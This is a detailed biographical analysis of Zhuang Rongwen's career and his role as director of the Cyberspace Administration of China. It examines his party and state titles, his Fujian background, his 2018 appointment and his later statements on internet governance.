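# The Career of Zhuang Rongwen, Director of the Cyberspace Administration of China

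## The three offices Zhuang Rongwen holds

Since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen (庄荣文) has headed the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national regulator of online content, data and, in large part, AI services. He was born in Quanzhou, in the southeastern province of Fujian, in February 1961 and trained as an engineer. He also holds two Communist Party offices, as deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department and director of the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The CAC gave all three titles on 1 December 2026, when it reprinted his article *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026) from the party journal *Qiushi*.

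His title as regulator comes last in that list. The CAC's website and press reports used the same order in 2022, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese digital policy. Foreign companies deal with Zhuang mostly as a regulator, but Chinese protocol puts his propaganda post first. The second and third titles refer to the same job.

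### One organisation, two names

The Chinese Communist Party stands above China's government, which is led by the State Council, and has its own departments and commissions. Most offices belong to either the party or the government, but the CAC belongs to both, an arrangement known in Chinese as "one institution with two nameplates". CAC is its state name. Its party name is the Commission Office, and it serves as the permanent staff of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which sets the party's internet and cybersecurity policy.

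NPC Observer's *State Council AKA Central People's Government* (2023), a chart of China's central government, marks the CAC as "same as" the Commission Office. The two are one organisation, which can sign letters under either name. The chart gives a different label to bodies such as the National Press and Publication Administration, which survives as a state name while the Central Propaganda Department performs its functions. The CAC has not been absorbed into a larger party department in this way.

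DigiChina found that the CAC generally uses its state name, rather than its Party name, to issue rules, punish companies and meet foreign governments. These powers come from a 2014 State Council notice, which put it in charge of online content; the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, which added the coordination of cybersecurity work across ministries; and two 2021 laws, which extended its authority to data security and personal information.

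Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, told Kuo (2023) for *In a League of Its Own* that running the Commission's secretariat under its party name gives the CAC direct access to the top leadership, because it supplies the Commission with information and then carries out its decisions. He also thought the party identity gave the CAC more political clout than an ordinary ministry has. That clout has had limits. By his account, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security fought over data protection for years, and few regulations resulted.

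The party name also seems to exempt the organisation from much disclosure. According to DigiChina, the CAC does not publish its budget, its internal structure or the annual report on open government information that Chinese law requires of administrative agencies. It is unclear whether anyone can sue the CAC. In 2019 a court held that its counterpart in Harbin was not an administrative organ and so could not be sued. A year later the Shanghai counterpart appeared as a defendant and apparently did not object. DigiChina found no case against the central body.

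### From a sub-office to a party commission, 2011 to 2023

Before 2011, no single body was in charge of the Chinese internet. Ministries and media regulators each oversaw part of it and fought over jurisdiction. *The Pivot in Chinese Cybergovernance* (Creemers, 2015) describes how a dispute between the press regulator and the Ministry of Culture over who licensed online games shut down World of Warcraft in China for five months.

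In May 2011 the State Council's General Office set up the State Internet Information Office to centralize control of online content. At first it was a sub-office of the State Council Information Office and had no staff of its own. The latter was the government name for the party's External Propaganda Office, so the new regulator began inside the propaganda system. It still uses the same Chinese name, 国家互联网信息办公室, but its English name is now the Cyberspace Administration of China.

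On 27 February 2014 a new party body, the Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatisation, held its first meeting. A leading group brings the heads of ministries and party departments together under a senior politician. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, chaired this one. Creemers lists 22 members, including the premier, the governor of the central bank, the foreign minister and two senior military officers. The State Internet Information Office took on the group's daily work and became known in English as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In August the State Council issued an order telling every ministry and provincial government that the CAC was now responsible for online content, which DigiChina published in English as *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014).

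In March 2018 the party turned the leading group into a permanent Commission as part of a large reorganisation. The party argued in its plan, published in full in Xinhua's *中共中央印发《深化党和国家机构改革方案》* (2018), that because it leads everything, party and government bodies with similar duties should merge or share offices. The summary attached to CSIS's *Publication of the Full Text of the Plan for Deepening the Reform* (2018) describes the effect as a significant shift of authority from the State Council to the party. DigiChina noticed a sign of this shift in the bulleted list of its own components that the State Council published on 22 March 2018. The State Council included the CAC without a bullet, and explained that the CAC was one institution with two nameplates and belonged among the bodies directly under the party's Central Committee.

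Some accounts, including one from the London think tank Chatham House, date the CAC's move under direct party control to March 2023. This is probably a mistake, because the State Council's 2018 notice had already placed it there. Xinhua's (2023) summary of the March 2023 reform lists five changes to central party bodies, none of which concerns the CAC. Two concern finance, and the others concern science and technology, social work, and Hong Kong and Macao. NPC Observer's December 2023 chart shows the CAC with the same double identity as before.

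The 2023 reform left the CAC's formal status unchanged but affected a related field. *关于国务院机构改革方案的说明* (Xiao, 2023), the official explanation of the State Council's part of the plan, listed data management among the fields to reorganise, and a new National Data Administration under the state planning agency took charge of the digital economy.

The larger change of 2023 was not announced. In *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say*, published in March 2024, the South China Morning Post cited three official sources as saying that Xi had handed the Commission to Cai Qi. One of them placed the handover in the first half of 2023. The newspaper's best public evidence was a cybersecurity meeting in July 2023, attended by the Commission's members, at which Cai was the most senior official present and read out a directive from Xi. In November 2023 Creemers still described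 Xi as chair.

Cai ranks fifth in the party and directs its General Office, which is why the press calls him Xi's chief of staff. In June 2026 he also took over the Central Party School, as Ma reported in *Xi Jinping’s ‘chief of staff’ Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm*. Even *Right-hand man*, a 2026 profile of Cai, says only that he "is thought to lead" the Commission. He is very likely Zhuang's superior there, but the evidence is still limited to unnamed officials and the seating at a meeting.

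### The seat in the Central Propaganda Department

The Central Propaganda Department (officially the Publicity Department in English) directs media and ideology for the party, with wide reach over the older media. It performs the functions of both the press administration and the State Council Information Office, which presents the government's views to foreign audiences. In 2014 it absorbed the party office that operated under the Information Office's name, as Sinopsis' *Xi’s centralisation of external propaganda* describes.

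The internet regulator grew out of the same group of offices. Its first director, in 2011, was already a deputy head of the department, and directors have continued to hold both posts. In the interview with Kuo, Creemers called the deputy post ex officio, meaning that it comes with the directorship. (The printed text calls CAC directors "heads" of the department, evidently a slip for "deputy heads".) Zhuang, however, had already been a deputy head for a few months when he became director in 2018.

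The overlap has a practical reason. A newspaper, its website and its social media account carry the same story, and the party wants one line on it. The CAC's director, who can give orders to platforms, also helps run the department that decides that line. One of the South China Morning Post's sources said that most of the Commission's own work is spreading the party's messages online. That description fits poorly with the CAC's large role in data and cybersecurity, though it may well reflect how Beijing officials see the institution.

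### Whom Zhuang answers to

Two cases show what the titles mean in practice. The first is a rule on overseas listings. On 2 July 2021 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after it had raised US$4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange. Existing rules did not clearly cover share sales abroad. On 10 July the CAC published a draft rule that would require certain companies with the data of more than a million people to undergo a review before listing overseas.

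An ordinary minister who issues a rule answers for it to the premier and the State Council. Zhuang's organisation issued rules under its state name and through the state procedure, but it was under the Commission, then still led by Xi. The review rules put the Commission in charge of the process and give it a final say in approvals. The premier, Li Keqiang, had a voice as a vice chair of the Commission in 2018, but the Commission was a party body and Xi chaired it.

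When the CAC orders a social media platform to delete posts about an industrial accident, its legal authority again comes from the state, through the 2014 notice. Local offices handle most enforcement, and the central office keeps the most important cases. But deciding whether the posts are harmful means judging what the public ought to read, and on that subject Zhuang is subordinate to the head of the Central Propaganda Department, where he is a deputy head. In 2015, Creemers described the reporting lines of Lu Wei, who then held the same posts. As deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, Lu reported to its head, Liu Qibao, and to Liu Yunshan, the member of the Politburo Standing Committee (the party's innermost leadership) responsible for propaganda. As director of the CAC, Lu reported directly to Xi. Creemers called the relationship between the two bureaucracies unclear.

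Zhuang's titles suggest that he answers chiefly to the Commission for rules, and also to the propaganda leadership for deletions. The CAC has never explained how it and the Commission make decisions together, and a sensitive deletion could easily go to both the Commission and the propaganda leadership at once.

The question may also matter less than it did in Lu's day, because Zhuang's two reporting lines probably meet in Cai, one step below the top. Lu's ran through different people and met only at the top. If the South China Morning Post's sources are right, Cai holds both the propaganda portfolio and the Commission, and the newspaper reported that he still answers to Xi.

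### How such a career becomes known

The CAC publishes little about its staff beyond brief biographies of its director and deputy directors. Zhuang's speaker biography for MWC Barcelona, a telecommunications trade fair, is a typical official résumé. It lists a doctorate in engineering, the rank of senior engineer, and, without dates, earlier posts at the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office, the CAC (as a deputy), and the Central Propaganda Department. It also calls Zhuang "Minister" of the CAC and "Vice Minister" of the Publicity Department, which are English courtesy titles for director and deputy head. Readers comparing sources could mistake such variants for separate posts.

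Appointment notices are better for dates, but they are very short. The CAC announced Zhuang's directorship in what *China Has Named a New Cyberspace Czar to Police Its Internet* (Tozer, 2018) called a brief statement. When the previous director, Xu Lin, was appointed, the state news agency Xinhua reported only the change of names and a list of his past assignments, without explanation or context (Hong Kong Free Press, 2016). A single promotion can also have two dates, because the CAC's leaders receive their party post first and the matching State Council appointment afterwards.

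The reasons for Zhuang's appointment have to be sought in press reports, where the evidence is weaker. Tozer described Zhuang as a close associate of Xi, and South China Morning Post's *Beijing names new internet watchdog as China keeps door closed* mentioned that he had earlier worked under Xi in Fujian. Both reports suggest that Xi may have picked a man he knew. Outsiders had reasoned in the same way about Xu, who worked under Xi in Shanghai for seven months; the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that this "may have played a role" in Xu's rise at the CAC. The evidence supports little more than that for either man. Having served in the same province as a future leader shows that two people could have known each other, but not how well, or whether it mattered when the post became vacant.

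The notices don't show who else was considered or who proposed Zhuang. A résumé also doesn't show what a person did in a post. The Barcelona biography, for example, covers Zhuang's three years as a deputy director of the CAC in one line and doesn't mention which parts of the agency's work he supervised.

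## Engineering, economic planning and overseas Chinese affairs, to 2015

Zhuang began working in internet regulation at 54, when he joined the CAC in August 2015. Until 2010 he had worked in Fujian, first in economic planning and then in science administration. He then spent almost five years in Beijing at the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office, the State Council office for relations with Chinese people living abroad. The biographies published when he became CAC director in 2018 list no propaganda or press post in Fujian.

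### An engineer's education

Zhuang graduated from Hohai University in Nanjing, which specialises in hydraulic engineering and water resources, so water engineering is a reasonable guess for his subject. The MWC Barcelona biography lists a doctorate in engineering but not the university, subject or year.

Chinese officials often take doctorates part-time in mid-career, so it would be useful to know the year Zhuang received his. An early degree would suggest that he had once meant to be a researcher, while a late one might have been earned alongside a government job.

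"Senior engineer" is a professional title that assessors in China award for qualifications and experience. People keep it when they move into administration, so it does not show what Zhuang was doing at any particular time. CCAS's *China-Internal*, a news item with commentary from an Indian research centre, describes him early in his career as "an engineer and economic planner" but does not say where he worked as an engineer. He may have spent years on dams and canals, or he may have earned the title in a planning office, reading other engineers' proposals.

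He joined the Communist Party in June 1987, at 26. He began his career in his home province, according to *Cyber sector authority undergoes reshuffle* (Cao, 2018), a report for the state newspaper China Daily. His first post with a firm date came 23 years after he joined the Party.

### Planning and science in Fujian

State media named the same two Fujian employers in 2018. Beijing Review's *New Cyberspace Affairs Head* (2018) lists the Fujian Provincial Development and Reform Commission and then the Fujian Provincial Department of Science and Technology. Cao lists them in the same order, and neither account includes a rank or a year. The order is probably chronological, since CCAS also puts the science post after the planning ones.

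China's national planning body became the National Development and Reform Commission only in 2003, and its provincial counterparts took matching names. CCAS mentions an "economic-planning committee" in the 1990s, which is almost certainly the same Fujian body under an earlier name. Cao calls the science department a "bureau", which normally refers to a city's office, so Beijing Review's "department" is the better translation for a province.

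A provincial planning body drafts the five-year plan and strongly influences which investments go ahead. If a city wants a new port, for instance, it submits a proposal. The planners check it against the provincial plan and the available money, then approve it, send it back or pass it up to Beijing. An engineer is useful in such an office. Zhuang seems to have stayed a long time. The South China Morning Post, paraphrasing his official biography, describes him as an economic planning official in Fujian "for many years" and does not mention the science department.

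That department funds research and supports technology companies. CCAS says that Zhuang became its director, but it gives no source or date, and no other account says so. The claim is plausible because his next job, head of a department in a central ministry, has the same rank, so the transfer to Beijing would have been a sideways move. But if he had been only a deputy director in Fujian, it would have been an ordinary promotion, so his later career does not settle the matter. One might expect state media to have mentioned that he had run a provincial department, but their notices were so short that they gave no rank for his other early posts either.

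The evidence that Zhuang did no propaganda work is stronger. The accounts in Beijing Review, China Daily and the South China Morning Post are official or draw on an official biography, and none of them places him in a propaganda department, newspaper or broadcaster in Fujian. The South China Morning Post concluded that his career had "little to do with ideology control" before 2015. Biographies this brief could leave out a junior post, particularly from the 1980s. They are less likely to have left out a senior one in 2018, when Zhuang was taking over a censorship agency and such experience would have been worth publicizing.

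### How close was Zhuang to Xi Jinping?

Xi Jinping was also in Fujian for much of this time. He became a deputy party secretary of the province in 1995 and its governor in 1999, and left in October 2002. Zhuang's known posts compare with Xi's as follows.

| Period | Zhuang | Xi |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2002 | Senior posts in the provincial planning body; titles and exact years unknown | Deputy party secretary of Fujian; governor from 1999 |
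| 2002 to 2010 | Still in Fujian; date of the move to the science department unknown | Zhejiang, then Shanghai, and Beijing from 2007 |
| December 2010 to August 2015 | Overseas Chinese Affairs Office, Beijing | Vice-president; party general secretary from November 2012 |

The first row depends on CCAS, which says that Zhuang held these posts "during" Xi's time as deputy party secretary. The dates are for Xi's tenure, so Zhuang could have held the posts for all seven years or only some of them.

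Even so, the overlap is probably real. The planning body was part of the provincial government, so anyone who worked there while Xi was governor worked under him, as did every other official in that government. Before 1999 the connection was looser, because Xi held a provincial party post and another man was governor.

How often the two met would have depended on Zhuang's rank, which the phrase "senior posts" does not specify. A deputy head of the planning body would have briefed the governor fairly regularly, while the head of one of its divisions might have seen him only a few times a year, at large meetings.

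Tozer, whose article appeared in Fortune on 1 August 2018, offers no evidence for her stronger claim that Zhuang is a "close associate" of Xi. *China Names New Internet Overseer* (2018), an extract from a longer news report, appeared in China-US Focus the next day and calls Zhuang only "an official seen as an associate" of Xi. Both texts mention a "brief statement" from a "powerful" internet regulator, refer to Xi's plans to make China a "cyberpower", and end their description of the agency with nearly the same list of duties. They very likely share a source. If so, they count as one piece of evidence, and "seen as an associate" may have become "close associate" in rewriting.

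The South China Morning Post called Xu Lin "a former aide to Xi in Shanghai" but did not describe Zhuang that way.

Zhuang's career after 2002 gives the stronger claim little support. He stayed in Fujian for another eight years after Xi went to Zhejiang, and a patron might have found him a job elsewhere sooner. He did reach vice-ministerial rank in June 2014, when Xi had led the party for a year and a half. That would fit patronage, but every official who reached that rank after 2012 did so under Xi.

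None of the 2018 accounts contains specific evidence of a personal tie, such as a period as Xi's secretary, a project the two worked on together, or a recollection by either man. The evidence therefore doesn't support calling Zhuang a "close associate" of Xi.

### The "Digital Fujian" programme

The "Digital Fujian" project seems at first to supply the missing link. Xinhua's *“数字福建”照见“数字中国”* (2026) reports that the proposal reached Xi, then governor, shortly before the National Day holiday in 2000. On 12 October he replied with a full page of handwritten-style instructions, telling the provincial government to support the idea and set up a leading group under his leadership. The plan was to put government services and the wider economy on computer networks. It was so unfamiliar that one participant remembered wondering whether "digital" meant the economic figures in officials' reports.

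According to China Daily, the programme soon entered the party's proposal for Fujian's tenth five-year plan. Five-year plans were the planning body's main business, and Zhuang may still have been working there. By 2019 the planning body's successor had a digital division, whose director appears in China Daily's *Fujian capitalizes on digital future with industrial park* (2019). These facts don't establish that Zhuang helped Xi build his first digital programme, though they could suggest it.

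But nobody has shown that he did. Xinhua's account quotes unnamed participants and does not name Zhuang. The digital division is evidence about the commission nine years after Zhuang left the province. A membership list of Xi's leading group, or the names of the officials who drafted that part of the plan, would be much better evidence. Without such records, Zhuang's part in Digital Fujian is unknown, and he may have had none.

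### The Overseas Chinese Affairs Office, 2010 to 2015

In December 2010 Zhuang became head of the Department of Economy, Science and Technology at the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office. His background could explain the appointment without any help from Xi. He comes from Quanzhou in Fujian, one of the main provinces of Chinese emigration, and many descendants of Quanzhou emigrants live in Southeast Asia. He had also worked in both of the department's fields.

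The South China Morning Post describes his work there as handling complaints and petitions from overseas Chinese about economic issues. Such a petition is a request for officials to step in when someone has failed to resolve a problem locally. For example, a businesswoman from Malaysia who has opened a factory in China might believe that her local partner has copied her designs. She could go to court, but she could also write to the office in Beijing, which could take up her case with the local government.

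This was probably only part of the job. *Report to the State Council on Work to Protect the Rights* (2018) gives a fuller picture of the office. It is a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, of a report that the office's director gave to the Chinese parliament in April 2018. CSET's summary identifies recruiting scientific and technical talent as one of China's main priorities in dealing with Chinese people abroad. It also mentions the obstacles that foreign citizens of Chinese descent met in China: institutions that would not accept their foreign identity documents, trouble finding schools and health care for their families, and theft of intellectual property.

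Recruiting and handling complaints were connected, because an engineer in California was less likely to move a company to China if her children could not get into a school there or if she expected to lose her patents. A department for economy, science and technology would naturally have dealt with the recruiting and at least the business complaints. However, the report dates from nearly three years after Zhuang left, and priorities may have changed by then.

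Zhuang became a deputy director of the whole office in June 2014, his first post at vice-ministerial rank. He also sat on its party group, the small committee of senior party members that leads a government body from within. The office's director at the time, Qiu Yuanping, was arguing for a broader approach that would combine resources at home and abroad and look beyond particular regions. Xi had called for something similar, which he named "big overseas Chinese work", in 1995, when he was party secretary of Fuzhou. Zhuang, like everyone else in the office, was therefore working in a policy area in which Xi had a long-standing interest.

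The promotion also slightly complicates the South China Morning Post's remark about ideology. Besides looking after investors, the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office tried to keep people of Chinese descent well disposed towards Beijing, and it ran China News Service, a state news agency whose main audience was overseas. Zhuang had no obvious reason to be involved in this work as head of the economic department, but as a deputy director and member of the party group he shared responsibility for an organisation that ran a news agency.

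Chinese agencies divide their departments among the deputy directors, but it is unclear which ones Zhuang supervised. He may have kept the economic and scientific departments he already knew. He held the post for only fourteen months before moving to the CAC.

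## From deputy director to director, 2015 to 2018

Zhuang joined the CAC as a deputy director in August 2015, when Lu Wei was still running it. Xu Lin, who replaced Lu in June 2016, had arrived only weeks before Zhuang; Xinhua's *State Council appoints officials* (2015) dates Xu's state appointment to 2 July. Xu ranked first among three deputy directors, according to Davidson's Council on Foreign Relations article, *Leadership Change at Chinese Internet Regulator*. Davidson also mentioned reports that the CAC felt more like a start-up than a government office, with long hours and one of the youngest staffs of any central agency.

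### Speeches on the digital economy

No account of Zhuang's career names the departments he supervised as a deputy director. The only clues are a few public speeches.

Zhuang spoke on 17 December 2015 at the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government holds in the town of Wuzhen. CNNIC (2016), the centre that runs China's national domain registry, reported that he discussed how internet innovation could drive the economy. He quoted Xi's opening remarks and pointed to two State Council policies, one to promote big data and the other, "Internet Plus", to bring the internet into older industries. Executives from Airbnb and Facebook took part in the discussion that morning, as did Cheng Wei of DiDi, which the CAC put under cybersecurity review in 2021.

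On 12 April 2017 Zhuang spoke at the Internet Economy Summit in Hong Kong, an event marking twenty years since the city's return to Chinese rule. The Hong Kong government's press release, *A fruitful finale to Internet Economy Summit*, gives his subject as the development of "Internet Plus" on the mainland. The South China Morning Post highlighted his suggestion that Hong Kong embrace internet technology to speed up "digital economy development". Both are probably right, since Zhuang could have presented mainland policy as an example for the city to follow. The visit was partly diplomatic. Chief Executive Leung greeted Zhuang before any other guest and thanked the CAC for supporting the event, according to *Speech by CE at Internet Economy Summit 2017 Main Forum* (2017).

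Four months later, according to the South China Morning Post, Zhuang called the new "internet court" in Hangzhou, an eastern city where many technology companies are based, a new achievement in using the internet to administer the country. *Nation's first internet court up and running* (Cao, 2017) reports that the court hears six types of civil and administrative cases, including disputes over e-commerce and online intellectual property. The parties can settle a case online, so a shopper in another province could sue a Hangzhou seller over a fake handbag without travelling there. Zhuang may have made his remark at the court's launch in mid-August, although Cao's report quotes only the president of the Supreme People's Court.

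These speeches suggest that Zhuang handled the economic and technological side of the agency, which would suit an engineer and former planner. Liu Liehong, who replaced him as deputy director in 2018, had run a state-owned electronics group, so the party may have wanted a deputy director who knew industry. But officials naturally talk about technology at technology conferences. Even if Zhuang also supervised the deletion of posts, he would have had little reason to mention it in Hong Kong.

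### The party's rebuke of 2017

Zhuang flew to Hong Kong just after a team from the party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection had examined the CAC from early March to early April 2017. The team's head, Ning Yanling, said the agency had "for a period" failed to carry out Xi's instructions resolutely and promptly enough, as Gan reported in *Communist Party rebukes China’s internet watchdog for ‘lax’ control over cyberspace*. The inspectors did not say which instructions they meant. They also found a lack of political responsibility at the agency.

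This criticism was more than a year old when Tozer mentioned it in August 2018. Tozer gave no date, which makes it look like part of the immediate build-up to Zhuang's appointment. Tozer added that onlookers connected it to Lu Wei's time as director, and the words "for a period" do sound like a reference to the past. But Gan's example of Xi's demands was a meeting in April 2016 at which Xi called for a "good online ecology", with a stronger government role in restricting content. Lu stepped down about ten weeks later, so if the inspectors had those demands in mind, most of the delay happened under Xu.

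Zhuang was a deputy director throughout. The inspectors criticised the agency as a whole, and there is no sign that they singled him out. Xu stayed on as director for another year, and both men later moved to higher posts, so the rebuke evidently did not ruin the careers of those still at the agency.

### The promotions of 2018

In March 2018 the party reorganised its central bodies and broke up the ministry for press, publishing, film and broadcasting. This left several senior posts to fill, and Zhuang changed jobs twice in the next five months.

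| Date in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|
| By 18 April | Becomes a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department |
| 23 April | State Council removes him as a deputy director of the CAC |
| April or 24 May | Becomes head of the National Press and Publication Administration |
| July | Becomes director of the National Office Against Pornographic and Illegal Publications |
| 31 July | Party names him director of the Commission Office; public statement on 1 August |
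| 21 August | State Council names him director of the CAC and ends his press and copyright posts |

The removal in April is easy to miss because Xinhua's *State Council appoints, removes officials* (2018) reported it in one line at the end of a list. Zhuang had left the CAC three months before he returned from the propaganda department to lead it, but several accounts from that summer, including China Media Project's *This Week in China’s Media* (2018), describe him as a deputy director of the agency who moved up to the top job.

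Zhuang's post at the press administration was the first in his known career to involve the press. The South China Morning Post and China Daily date his appointment to April, but Covington's *More Officials Appointed to Lead Film and Media Authorities in China* (2018), a law firm's briefing for clients, gives 24 May. Most likely, the party decided in April and the formal state appointment followed a month later, though neither newspaper explains its date.

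According to Covington, the office drafts policy for newspapers and publishers, coordinates the censorship of publications and supervises their import. It doubles as the National Copyright Administration, so Zhuang was also responsible for copyright. A British publisher registering a book in China would have dealt with the national authorities under Zhuang, while a Shanghai publisher would have gone to a local office. Like Zhuang, the heads of the film and broadcasting regulators and of the new state broadcaster were deputy heads of the propaganda department. His party rank that spring was therefore usual for someone running a branch of the media, and was not by itself a sign that he would lead the CAC.

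Zhuang's post combating pornographic and illegal publications probably came with the press job, since the two fields overlap. "Illegal" covers banned political books as well as unlicensed printing. This post is not listed in the State Council's August notice, so it is unclear when Zhuang gave it up.

On 31 July, Zhou Zuyi, a deputy head of the party's Organization Department, which manages senior appointments, told a meeting of CAC officials that Zhuang would replace Xu. The Commission announced the change on its website the next day, though some accounts, such as USITO's *CAC Leadership Changes*, date the announcement to 31 July. According to Cao's *New head for cyberspace watchdog* (2018), the website statement named Zhuang head of the Commission Office, the party title. On 1 August he still headed the press administration.

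Zhuang received the state title separately. The State Council made him director of the CAC and removed Xu from that post in a notice of 21 August, according to Xinhua's *State Council appoints, removes officials* (2018). For three weeks, Zhuang ran the organisation under its party name while Xu was formally still its director under its state name. This probably made little difference within the organisation, but it explains why sources disagree on whether Zhuang took office in July or August.

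The same notice made Xu director of the State Council Information Office and Zhuang one of its deputy directors, so Zhuang was once again nominally a deputy to Xu. Lu had also held the deputy title while he ran the CAC. The CAC listed three titles for Zhuang in December 2026, and the deputy directorship was not among them.

The party may well have meant Zhuang to stay at the press administration when it promoted him in April, then changed its mind by July. It gave him the anti-pornography office as well just weeks before he left. In mid-September the press administration still had no new head, according to MacroPolo's *In Xi We Trust* (2018), an analysis from an American research group. The April promotion could have been preparation for July, since the CAC's director also sits in the propaganda department, but the party had no need to move Zhuang there first, as it had given Xu both posts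 together in June 2016. The press administration expanded significantly after Zhuang left, taking over the licensing of online games in early September.

### Lu Wei, Xu Lin and Zhuang

Lu Wei rose through the Xinhua news agency to become one of its deputy heads, then served as a vice-mayor of Beijing and head of the city's propaganda department before taking over the internet regulator in 2013. The South China Morning Post recalled him as a "flamboyant" gatekeeper courted by technology executives, including Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. The party opened an investigation into Lu in November 2017 and expelled him in February 2018. Its inspectors called him "tyrannical" and accused him, among other things, of using every means to build personal fame. A court later sentenced him to 14 years in prison for taking bribes worth about 32 million yuan.

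Prosecutors announced the bribery charge against Lu on Monday 30 July 2018, the day before the meeting that installed Zhuang. The press reported the two events together, and the timing may have suited the party, but it could also be a coincidence. The prosecutors announced Lu's case with those of two other officials, which suggests that they were following their own schedule. The South China Morning Post had reported the coming change at the CAC the week before.

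Xu Lin's career was more varied. He started out at a Shanghai middle school and later spent three years as a party official in Tibet. Back in Shanghai, he ran a state-owned farming company and then the city's civil affairs bureau. A colleague at the bureau remembered him as a "workaholic" in a 2007 profile that Hong Kong Free Press translated. From 2013 to 2015 he was the city's propaganda chief. In a 2013 *Qiushi* article, which Davidson summarised, Xu argued that measuring and shaping opinion online should be "of the utmost importance" to propaganda officials. Davidson found these views orthodox and thought Xu lacked Lu's panache but was probably an effective administrator.

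Lu and Xu had each run a major city's propaganda department before joining the CAC, which Zhuang had never done. But he knew the agency better than they had when they took it over, because he had been a deputy director for nearly three years. Xu had been one for a year, and Lu had come straight from Beijing's city government.

The South China Morning Post wrote that both Zhuang and Xu kept low profiles. Zhuang's speeches as a deputy director support this description. In them he quoted Xi, cited State Council documents and praised a court.

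### Why the party chose Zhuang

The party gave no reason for its choice. Most outside accounts pointed to Xi. In late July, Zhou, Choi and Gan, in *Xi Jinping to shake up propaganda, censorship chiefs*, cited two people briefed on the changes and wrote that Xi was installing allies in a system damaged by scandal. MacroPolo also mentioned the Fujian connection, but noted that Chinese leaders normally give such jobs to people they trust and that it was hard to say how much the reshuffle revealed about propaganda as a whole.

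The claim about Zhuang's link to Xi grew stronger during August. On 1 August the South China Morning Post wrote only that Zhuang had worked under Xi. Later that month, in the same newspaper, Gan's *China names former internet tsar Xu Lin as new international propaganda chief* called him "another former aide to Xi". Chinascope's *Xi’s Trusted Subordinates Take over Key Propaganda Posts*, a summary of a Voice of America report, used almost the same words. Neither the article nor the summary gives evidence that he was ever on Xi's staff.

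A possible link to Huang Kunming has had less attention. Huang had also spent part of his career in Fujian. He became head of the Central Propaganda Department after the party congress of October 2017, and Zhuang became one of his deputies about six months later. Huang could have known Zhuang, or known of him, and recommended him. Like the story about Xi, this is a guess based on two men having worked in the same province.

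Chinascope's summary adds a factional explanation, that Xi was clearing out the network of former propaganda chief Liu Yunshan, which had included Lu Wei. An official from outside the propaganda system would have been useful for that. However, Zhuang joined the CAC while Lu ran it and Liu oversaw propaganda, so he cannot have looked like their opponent in 2015.

Zhuang's technical training is an even weaker explanation for his appointment. State media mentioned in 2018 that he was a senior engineer, but only as a biographical detail. Zhou and colleagues reported that the shake-up was meant to improve China's image abroad and tighten control of opinion at home, and an engineering degree helps with neither, though Liu Liehong's arrival from the electronics industry that summer might suggest that the party wanted more technical knowledge at the CAC. DigiChina noted in *China’s New Top Internet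 Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* (2018) that Zhuang's first major statement as director, published that September, dealt with propaganda and contained little about the agency's economic and cybersecurity work.

Zhuang's low profile probably helped. After Lu, the party had good reason to avoid another celebrity, and it chose quiet men twice in a row. But most senior Chinese officials are quiet in public, so this preference can't have ruled out many candidates.

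Zhuang's experience is a more ordinary and better documented explanation for his promotion. By July 2018 he had spent nearly three years helping to run the CAC and had just joined the leadership of the department that the CAC's director must work with. Xu had also been a deputy director before he took over. This doesn't explain why the party chose Zhuang over the agency's other deputy directors, and a recommendation from Xi or Huang may have helped.

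## Actions and public statements as director since 2018

Zhuang set out his first programme as director on 16 September 2018, less than four weeks after the State Council confirmed him. Two more long statements followed, an interview in December 2025 and an article in December 2026. Officials of his rank usually have staff to draft such texts, which state the party's position, so they are good evidence of what the CAC intended but not of what Zhuang privately thought.

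### The essay of 2018

Zhuang's 2018 essay in *Qiushi* responded to a speech by Xi at a national propaganda conference. In DigiChina's translation, he complained that "everyone has a microphone". The party had managed the news by deciding who could gather and edit it, but that no longer worked in a country with more than 800 million internet users. A rumour about a chemical leak, for example, could reach millions of people before any editor saw it.

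Zhuang wanted platforms to act as the "first line of defense" and deal with trouble at its source. Provincial internet offices might get more power over content, with closer supervision of how they used it. A national command system would connect the big platforms so that officials could respond quickly to a surge of public anger. He also wanted more journalists from the established media to become "Big Vs", verified users with large followings who often lead opinion on Chinese social media. The programme also included developing technical tools to manage recommendation algorithms, short videos, live streaming and group chats.

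Zhuang said officials should "resolutely control" material that distorts the party's history, attacks its policies or rejects its leadership. He wanted them to be more patient with other complaints, even fierce ones, and to help or explain where they could. Presumably this allowed people to complain about local failures, such as a county not repairing a bridge, but not to blame them on one-party rule.

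Little of this was original. Zhuang credited Xi with the idea of the internet as the "biggest of variables". DigiChina found many of the themes familiar but identified one fairly new phrase, a call for "a people's war for the governance of the online environment", which meant enlisting ordinary users as well as officials and journalists. A study group inside the CAC had published a much broader article in the same journal a year earlier, when Xu was director.

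### The interview of 2025

People's Daily (2025) published its interview with Zhuang on 2 December 2025, prompted by the Central Committee's plan to make China a leading "cyber power" between 2026 and 2030. In his first answer, Zhuang reviewed the previous five years. He still began with propaganda and the removal of harmful content, then turned to computer chips, basic software, 6G research and the digital economy, and finally to the protection of data and critical infrastructure. He described a national defence system in which discovering a serious threat at one point protects the whole network. He gave AI safety a single clause, saying that its governance had continued to deepen.

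This wider range is probably due more to the different occasions than to any change in priorities since 2018, because the essay was a response to a speech on propaganda and the interview accompanied a five-year plan.

### The article of 2026

Four days before the interview appeared, Xi had led a Politburo study session on "online ecosystem governance", the official term for controlling what circulates online and how platforms and users behave. Zhuang's 2026 article in *Qiushi* is largely a commentary on Xi's speech at that session, with Xi's words in quotation marks. Its bluntest line is from Xi, who said that a party that cannot pass the test of the internet cannot pass the test of staying in power for the long term. The demand for "long-term mechanisms" is also Xi's, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi stresses improving long-term mechanisms for cyberspace governance* (2025).

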